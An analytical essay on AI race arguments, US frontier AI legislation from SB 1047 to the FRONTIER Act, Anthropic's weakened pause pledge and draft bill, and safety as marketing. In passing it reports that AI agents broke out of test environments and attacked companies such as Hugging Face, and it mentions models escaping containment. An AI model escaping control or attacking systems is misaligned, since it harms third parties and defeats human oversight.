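Abiri accepts the race premise for the sake of argument and still argues for more regulation, so the premise doesn't automatically lead to Cruz's conclusion. But Abiri's argument supports testing and audits much better than it supports a pause. Well-designed audits might slow development only a little, or even speed it up, whereas a pause would slow it by design.

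Abiri's evidence that leads are short also supports both sides. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety to get it, but it could also lose that lead by pausing for a few months. Whether the loss would matter depends on what the lead is worth. Abiri concedes that giving up safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead decisive, since the country with better AI could use it to pull further ahead. The same process could leave people with less control over the result, so it raises both the benefit of winning and the risk that no country gets that benefit.

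### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) says the community is now divided between a Camp A that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a Camp B that doesn't want to race to it at all. People in Camp A usually say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China for instance, and that their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B say the race itself is bad because superintelligence might be impossible to control or lead to tyranny or extinction.

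Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. In 2023 people from both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tegmark invited the chief executive of every American frontier developer to sign, and none did.

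He doesn't think Camp B has to give up competition. Under binding safety standards like those for medicines, he wrote, companies could still build powerful AI tools that people can control, and countries could use them to seek economic and military dominance. Only superintelligence would have to wait. An advocate could therefore tell a senator that America should lead in AI for medicine, industry and defence, and also ask for a treaty against superintelligence. She would have to explain how to distinguish those tools from superintelligence, which is difficult with general-purpose models.

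Several readers objected to Tegmark's division. One replied that some people work on safe superintelligence because they think nobody can stop the race, not because they like racing. That position is consistent with the second payoff table, where someone who puts *p* at 10% should race even though she would prefer that both countries slowed. Another reader, who leaned towards Camp A, complained that advocates of a ban had not worked out how a treaty would survive present politics, with Russia at war in Europe and China threatening an American ally. A third worried that a ban would drive development into secrecy.

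One commenter had moved in the opposite direction. He used to believe in building superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave this up when he realised how hard it would be to make such a system safe. He could change his mind without becoming less worried about evil people, because he now saw less value in winning the race.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Accepting an AI race evidently didn't stop Anthropic from promising to pause. Amodei told Congress in July 2023 that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Two months later, the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that came to include a promise to pause.

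The policy researchers Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, if a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be sure it was safe. Whether it stopped depended on the state of its own models and safeguards. But from version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

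Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception central to deciding whether to pause. According to the wording quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead" or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust safety measures. If competitors were moving ahead with weaker protections, Anthropic "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment". Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 by July.

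Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

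This argument is about the world's safety as well as Anthropic's market share. It could be correct, but only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and its presence at the frontier does more good than the extra competition does harm. Executives at every frontier developer can believe this about their own company. If they all do, each will see safety as a reason to continue rather than stop.

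Critics such as Tech Newsday say the change leaves no major AI developer with a binding public promise to halt if safety falls behind capability. Tech Newsday also noted that Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth around the time of the change, and that Anthropic was reportedly told to relax its safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. The reported demand concerned what the military could do with the models, not when to pause, though the timing looks bad. The old promise was also not strictly binding, because Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it.

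In the second payoff table, slowing only when the other player does is a sensible strategy, and Anthropic's new conditions come close to it. The strategy's weakness is that nobody has to slow first. If every developer adopted the same conditions and none had a significant lead, all of them could keep racing without breaking their commitments. Under its older policy, Anthropic had at least promised to slow first, unless a rival was already pressing ahead without similar safeguards.

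In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company that accepts the race can't call for a slowdown. It fits the narrower claim that such a company will stop offering to slow down by itself.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

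Anthropic's words about a significant lead suggest a more hopeful reply to the critics. A developer or country that is well ahead can slow down, use the time for safety work, and still finish first. Gaining a lead and slowing down would then be two stages of one plan, and advocates of American leadership would be helping to make a later slowdown possible.

The leader in an AI race can delay its work by as much as its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose America is six months ahead and China keeps its present pace. America can stop completely for six months before China draws level, or work at half speed for a year. In both cases it reaches any later stage six months after it otherwise would have.

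The US lead might last longer if China depends on copying American work, because a slower US would give it less to copy. Abiri cites two philosophers, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. In that case China might close most of the gap quickly and then struggle to overtake the US.

Abiri expects leads in AI to last months, not years. His Chatbot Arena figures are too old to measure today's gap, and a percentage on a leaderboard can't be converted into months. In the summer of 2026, Axios described China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as still closing the gap, so America was still ahead. A lead of several months could give developers time for longer testing or better security before a release. Pauses of five, ten or twenty years, which one of Tegmark's commenters mentioned, would outlast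 that lead and need China's agreement.

The leading country also has to be willing to stop while it is still ahead. Abiri describes the Regulation Sacrifice as a bet that a country can win first and fix the problems later. The plan to use a lead for safety carries the same risk that the later work never happens. America's leaders can call a two-month lead too small to allow a slowdown, and they can cite a two-year lead as evidence that the strategy is working. An advocate who relies on this reply should therefore say in advance how large a lead is enough and what America should do once it has that lead.

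The American lead is also held by several competing companies. A company six months ahead of China but only six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival can slow for six weeks before it loses first place. Using the rest of the national lead would require a federal law or an agreement among the companies, and Cruz would probably call the law a gift to China.

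## Have safety demands shrunk into transparency rules and voluntary pledges?

If pro-innovation arguments have led safety advocates to ask for less, their proposals should have become weaker since 2023, when some advocates wanted to require a government licence to train a frontier model. Bills are better evidence of this than speeches, because anyone can compare what they would require developers to do.

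In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was more cautious, proposing that governments set safety standards and make developers register and report, and suggesting licensing as one way to enforce the standards. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose models.

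None of these proposals became law. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, and in October President Biden ordered frontier developers to report their test results to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, four months before Altman asked senators for regulation that wouldn't slow development.

Some safety demands still went beyond transparency rules and voluntary pledges. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Congress didn't pass, would have required the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

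### What the bills and laws require

California came closest to a strong law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

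Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

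| Measure and status | Safety plan | Testing | Outside audit | Power to block or shut down | Liability | Penalties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047: vetoed, September 2024 | Required before training | Required before release | Yearly, from 2026 | Developer must be able to shut models down; state could seek a court order | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Yes, if signed |
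| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Developer must publish a plan and follow it | Developer must publish its risk assessments | None | None | None new for harm | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: takes effect January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | None | None | None new for harm | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes |
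| Federal FRONTIER Act: referred to House committees, July 2026 | As in SB 53, but the government sets minimum contents | Developer must assess each model and publish results | Yearly; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier's report every six months or sooner | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None new for developers | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension | Yes, if passed |
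| White House Accord: signed September 2026 | Internal controls | Left to the companies | External auditor | None | None | None | No |

Illinois went further than California and New York on audits. Its SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires annual outside audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote.

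The charge that only transparency rules and voluntary pledges remain is therefore too broad. SB 53 is mandatory, and it goes slightly beyond transparency because a large developer that ignores its published safety plan breaks California law. By contrast, the promise to pause that Anthropic weakened in February 2026 was company policy. Developers still decide what goes into their plans under SB 53, however, and can change them if they publish their reasons, so a developer with an undemanding plan can comply easily.

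The step down from SB 1047 to SB 53 was also smaller than it looks in the table. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. Much of that survived in SB 53.

The penalties shrank more. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million if it spent $1 billion. California can now fine a developer at most $1 million per violation.

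New York's governor cut her state's bill in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The ban was a safety standard because a court could have found a model too dangerous to release even if the developer had published everything about it.

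### How strong is the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act is the only measure in the table that would let an official stop a model without going to court first, yet its sponsors make a pro-innovation case for it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Trahan says it protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", and Obernolte says it will keep the United States the global leader in AI.

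The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without warning the developer if there was no time. That first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by showing again that the danger was imminent. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

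Short of an emergency, the bill is much less strict. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and recommend fixes if they had not. The developer would then have to say how it planned to respond, and the verifier would say whether the plan was enough. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the fixes. Unless the department used its power over safety plans to require more, a developer could fail its assessment, report the failure on time and keep selling the model until the danger became imminent.

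The bill defines a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. It would pass if its expected benefits were $500 billion and fail if they were $50 billion. Because the test weighs growth against safety, it allows more useful models to be more dangerous. It also compares releasing the model only with never releasing it, so a model could pass today even if six more months of safety work would halve the risk and cost little.

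One provision of the FRONTIER Act resembles licensing. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and filing a statement that names the company, its owners and its contacts. But the bill gives the government no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, whereas the agency proposed in 2023 would have decided whether a developer could proceed.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the bill's first version, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *FRONTIER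 Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the revised bill still needed work. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "only the first step".

### The White House Accord

The Accord best fits the charge that safety demands have shrunk into voluntary pledges. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the audit's findings without breaking any law.

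Two years earlier, in a statement after the veto of SB 1047, Senator Wiener praised the companies' commitments but said that voluntary ones "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The Accord calls for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not, so a voluntary pledge can cover more than a law. But the federal executive went from voluntary pledges in July 2023 to mandatory reporting that October and back to voluntary pledges in 2026, even though AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and attacked other companies.

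### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates were angrier about it than about the Accord, because this time the company that talks most about safety had chosen the terms.

The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credited it with good provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on the use of AI to automate AI research. His main complaints were about four other features:

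- The independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected them to compete for business by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
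- States could not enforce laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on frontier risk, and neither state legislatures nor state courts could suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never write standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. With state laws out of the way, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft could make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model. He noted that it told judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of not blocking it. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge would already have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe. The limit on state courts matters more. Mowshowitz reported that eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If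 the draft became law, a state court might no longer be able to grant that request.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz called the draft bill the kind he would expect from opponents of regulation. He wrote that it had stronger preemption, stronger transparency rules and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, which was already a compromise. He concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

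Bullock was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He liked its provision for auditors who work with a company continuously. But he said a bill written in October should go further than one written in July, because the summer's incidents had moved politicians towards safety. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that by Anthropic's own standard, the draft should have left state laws alone. In June the company had written that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and Bores said the draft was weaker than that framework.

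Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long public statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced and answered point by point. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legal language and left out some newer ideas the company was still working on.

On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic wanted a narrow federal override of state law in exchange for a national standard stronger than the states could achieve separately. He promised to revise the draft's language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any law that didn't limit regulation. Mowshowitz replied that the draft fell far short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should be required in return for preemption.

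Cimino wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, as they do over dangerous workplaces, but also to guard against abuse of the power. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so officials should stop the model first and argue about it later. The FRONTIER Act would let officials do this.

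They also disagreed about the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Cimino said it came directly from California law and agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without coming near the threshold. But he acknowledged one big improvement, that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release.

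Anthropic had reasons to fear the government that have little to do with innovation. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Bullock, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, said it might make sense to weaken the emergency and rule-making powers if one didn't trust the executive to use them responsibly. Such distrust could justify asking for a judge, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence or why state courts should lose the power to stop a model.

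### Did the framing lower the demands, or did the opposition?

Critics say safety demands have shrunk because advocates who promise not to hurt innovation stop asking for measures that might. Another possible explanation is that industry and its political allies would have defeated or weakened any strong demand, however its supporters described it. We would expect advocates to scale back their demands before anyone forces them to if the critics are right, but only after strong demands fail if opposition is the cause.

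The history of SB 1047 looks more like the second pattern. Wiener put "innovation" in the bill's title and still asked for shutdown controls, audits and large fines. The technology industry responded with an "intense lobbying campaign" (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Anthropic had first urged legislators, in July 2024, not to let the state punish developers before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener narrowed that power and dropped a proposed new regulator.

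Newsom's reasons for the veto also suggest that opposition mattered more than principle. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) points out early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Its main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller models could be just as dangerous. Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed, also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and it puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new law kept the feature he criticised and dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large fines.

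There was also an intellectual case for asking for less. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment, partly because governments lacked evidence about frontier AI and public information would help supply it. That reasoning doesn't depend on valuing growth. But the legislature followed the report's advice on transparency, whistleblowers and incidents while leaving out mandatory outside assessment, the part developers would have found hardest to control.

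The legislature also took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments. Instead, a state department would make recommendations to legislators. The amendments replaced safety protocols with published frameworks, which only large developers would have to write.

These concessions didn't satisfy the law's opponents. A draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and blamed such laws on people using fear to pursue regulatory capture, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. If a law with no audits and a $1 million fine drew that response, a licensing law would hardly have met less opposition, even if its supporters had talked only about danger.

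Pro-innovation language also doesn't obviously go with weak demands. In 2024 a bipartisan group in the U.S. Congress introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Its title fully embraces the race premise, but the bill would have created a federal AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. There are too few bills to prove that the framing has no effect, but these examples count against a strong effect.

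The critics have a better case with Anthropic's draft. Anthropic lowered its demands before any governor had threatened a veto or any committee had cut the draft down, and Cimino's remark about reluctant members of Congress suggests it did so partly because it was guessing what they would accept. This especially annoyed Mowshowitz, because a first draft sets the starting point for bargaining. But self-interest explains the same choices at least as well, since a developer benefits from a high bar for blocking its models whether it argues about innovation or extinction. A similar draft from an advocacy group with no commercial stake would be much stronger evidence for the critics.

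Opposition therefore explains most of the difference between SB 1047 and the laws that followed it. The pro-innovation framing may have helped the opposition, because supporters who promise a bill is good for innovation can lose the argument if a governor decides it isn't.

### Is transparency a first step or a ceiling?

Since 2025 the laws have mostly become stricter. California required published safety plans, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers and emergency suspensions. One of SB 1047's lost demands has also returned. In July 2026 Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Even Cruz, who has often warned that regulation helps China,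 has been working with two other senators on a bill whose drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to the same article.

It's less clear that transparency caused any of this. If it works as a first step, people should be able to use what they learn from the published plans and incident reports to argue for stronger rules. But the events that changed politicians' minds in the summer of 2026 were attacks by AI agents, and the best-known one was disclosed by its victim, Hugging Face. Legislators might have reacted the same way without SB 53.

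Preemption could turn a first step into an upper limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws, but they could not impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers to address catastrophic risk. The clause also bars states from trying to reduce that risk by requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so no state could revive the licensing idea of 2023. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill as introduced preempts fewer kinds of law but sets no end date.

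The FRONTIER Act would also make it easier to narrow the federal rules than to widen them. The Commerce Department could raise, but not lower, the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds at which the rules apply. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion shows how an early compromise can spread. SB 53 uses it to define the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose. In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the same figures also help determine when the government may stop a model. A high threshold does little harm in a disclosure law, where the worst result is a missing report, but in a law about stopping models it can force officials to wait until a disaster is both very large and about to happen.

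Future laws and the debates over them would show whether transparency rules are a first step toward stricter regulation or a ceiling on it. If they are a first step, we would expect California and New York to follow Illinois in requiring audits, and legislators to cite published plans or incident reports when they propose stricter rules. If they are a ceiling, opponents of stricter rules will say that developers already disclose enough, and a federal law will stop states from adding requirements. A federal law that set a minimum and left states free to exceed it would be strong evidence for the first-step view.

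The behaviour of the companies that supported transparency would also be evidence. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed much stronger legislation, which would let the government block unsafe models and leave states largely free to go further. Bullock liked the proposals but did not believe Anthropic would lobby for them, according to Common Dreams. He noted that the only federal bill the company had supported was its own October draft. He suggested writing Amodei's ideas into a bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support that bill.

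## Does safety work as advertising for AI developers?

Bullock's doubt about Amodei's proposals is a version of the marketing charge, because a developer can win praise for proposing a strict law that it never has to obey. Critics who say that safety works as advertising usually mean at least one of three things:

- Warnings of danger advertise power, since a product that could end the world must be very capable.
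- A reputation for safety wins customers, recruits and political goodwill.
- Safety language covers for risky work.

People often treat these claims as one, though it is hard to believe both that developers exaggerate a danger and that they hide it behind soothing words. A company might exaggerate the risk of extinction to distract people from harms it is causing now, but those are two different dangers, and a critic who thinks this is happening should say which one the company is exaggerating. The claim about reputation could be true even of a company that was completely honest about the risks.

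### Do warnings of danger sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. His main targets were academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into dire warnings. If a company claims that its adverts can control what people want, a critic who warns that the company is controlling people's minds repeats its sales pitch.

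Developers that warn about their own products now face the same suspicion. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, but released it that November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a programmer, claims that AI companies have repeated the same message ever since.

A share offering is a good test of this idea because the company wants to look valuable but can be sued for misleading buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, the company claimed "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings" and also warned of existential risks. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, told the newspaper that AI developers are unusual in calling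 their product both world-changing and dangerous, whereas dotcom companies could promise "big, safe growth". If investors like safe growth, warnings of existential risks seem unlikely to raise a company's share price.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's IPO filing lists risks, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so their length is weak evidence that fear works as advertising.

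Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger of AI in its filing for prospective investors. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If fear of AI attracts investors, Anthropic made little use of it in this filing.

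Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar complaint about Anthropic's public messaging overall. He concedes that Anthropic does very well by the standard of most companies, which never warn the public about their products unless the law requires it. But he thinks a company building something that endangers everyone must warn the public as loudly as it can. When he weights Anthropic's statements by how prominently the company displays them, he finds mostly reassurance. Amodei did put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but only when asked for a number in an on-stage interview. Amodei also told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", although he expects very powerful AI sooner than most people do.

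Bensinger's complaint and the charge of criti-hype can both be right if describing AI as moderately dangerous sells it best. A company that wanted to profit from fear would describe AI as dangerous in careless hands and itself as careful. It would not tell customers that its own product had a good chance of killing them. Amodei (2026) takes a position close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But he would write the same thing if he believed it, so readers can't tell from his words alone whether he is advertising.

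### What does a reputation for safety buy?

Amodei has said that safety helps Anthropic's sales. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

There is little outside evidence that safety works as advertising. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reported on a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, conducted in the first half of 2026. Their leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Those answers concern what buyers want from AI in general, and a buyer who wants productivity might still choose the vendor she trusts most.

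Anthropic's sales figures suggest that model quality matters a great deal to its customers. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But quarterly revenue growth then fell from 145% to 45%, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported, and Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to unpopular models and a strong new rival from OpenAI. If customers bought mainly for safety, an unpopular model would have hurt growth less. A good reputation could still decide a customer's choice between two models of similar quality.

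Businesses may also mean something narrower by safety than safety advocates do. A bank that wants a controllable model is worried about leaked data and wrong answers. It might pay well for protection against those but care little whether a later model could escape its developer's control.

In the prospectus, Anthropic described safety as both an asset and a burden. It warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Yeni Şafak quoted another warning, that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic would have had no reason to add the second warning if it thought safety was purely a competitive advantage.

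Anthropic also presented its legal structure as a sign of commitment. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust of financially disinterested members can elect most of the board. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the document, but noted that Anthropic told investors it could not assure them of achieving that purpose. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who value safety therefore rely heavily on the founders' intentions.

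Political goodwill is the hardest part of the claim to defend. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay on pacing that his calls for regulation have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The Trump administration has punished Anthropic more visibly than it has rewarded it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

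### How would a race to the top work?

Amodei wants safety to be good advertising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described the race to the top as an attempt to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". In his second essay, he explained how a careful developer could change its rivals' behaviour. It can publish safety techniques that they adopt, and its detailed accounts of the risks can help the public oversee the whole industry. Its responsible practices can also attract talented staff, which gives other companies a reason to match those practices.

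Amodei goes into most detail about recruitment. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it." He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

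The race to the top and the charge that safety work is marketing both assume that looking safe is good for business. If it were not, a company's rivals would have no commercial reason to copy its safety work. Showing that Anthropic benefits from its reputation is therefore not an objection to the strategy, which depends on that benefit. A critic has to show that the safety work is poor or that the strategy does harm in some other way.

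The evidence that the strategy works comes mainly from Amodei, who gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the recruiting idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down. Fore noted that the share offering made hundreds of employees millionaires, so some recruits must also have other reasons for joining. An independent survey of people who turned down each developer would be much better evidence.

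Rivals have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but Dubach (2026) pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain this just as well. A better example of a rival following Anthropic came in September 2026, when OpenAI promised to accept independent evaluators inside the company soon after Anthropic had done so, but both companies were under pressure from the summer's AI attacks.

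The race to the top will also favour some safety measures over others. A rival should copy a practice when the staff and customers it attracts are worth more than it costs. Publishing a risk report is cheap, so losing a few recruits to a competitor might be enough to make a company do it. Halting a major model could cost billions, and a better reputation would hardly ever earn that back. Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to pause fits this pattern, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. Advocates who rely on the race to the top will still need laws to require safety measures that lose companies money.

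### Does leading on safety speed up the race?

Amodei says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But Anthropic has long held that leading on safety requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Amodei accepts that this creates a "real tension". A leading company has more influence over its rivals but also pushes the whole field to move faster.

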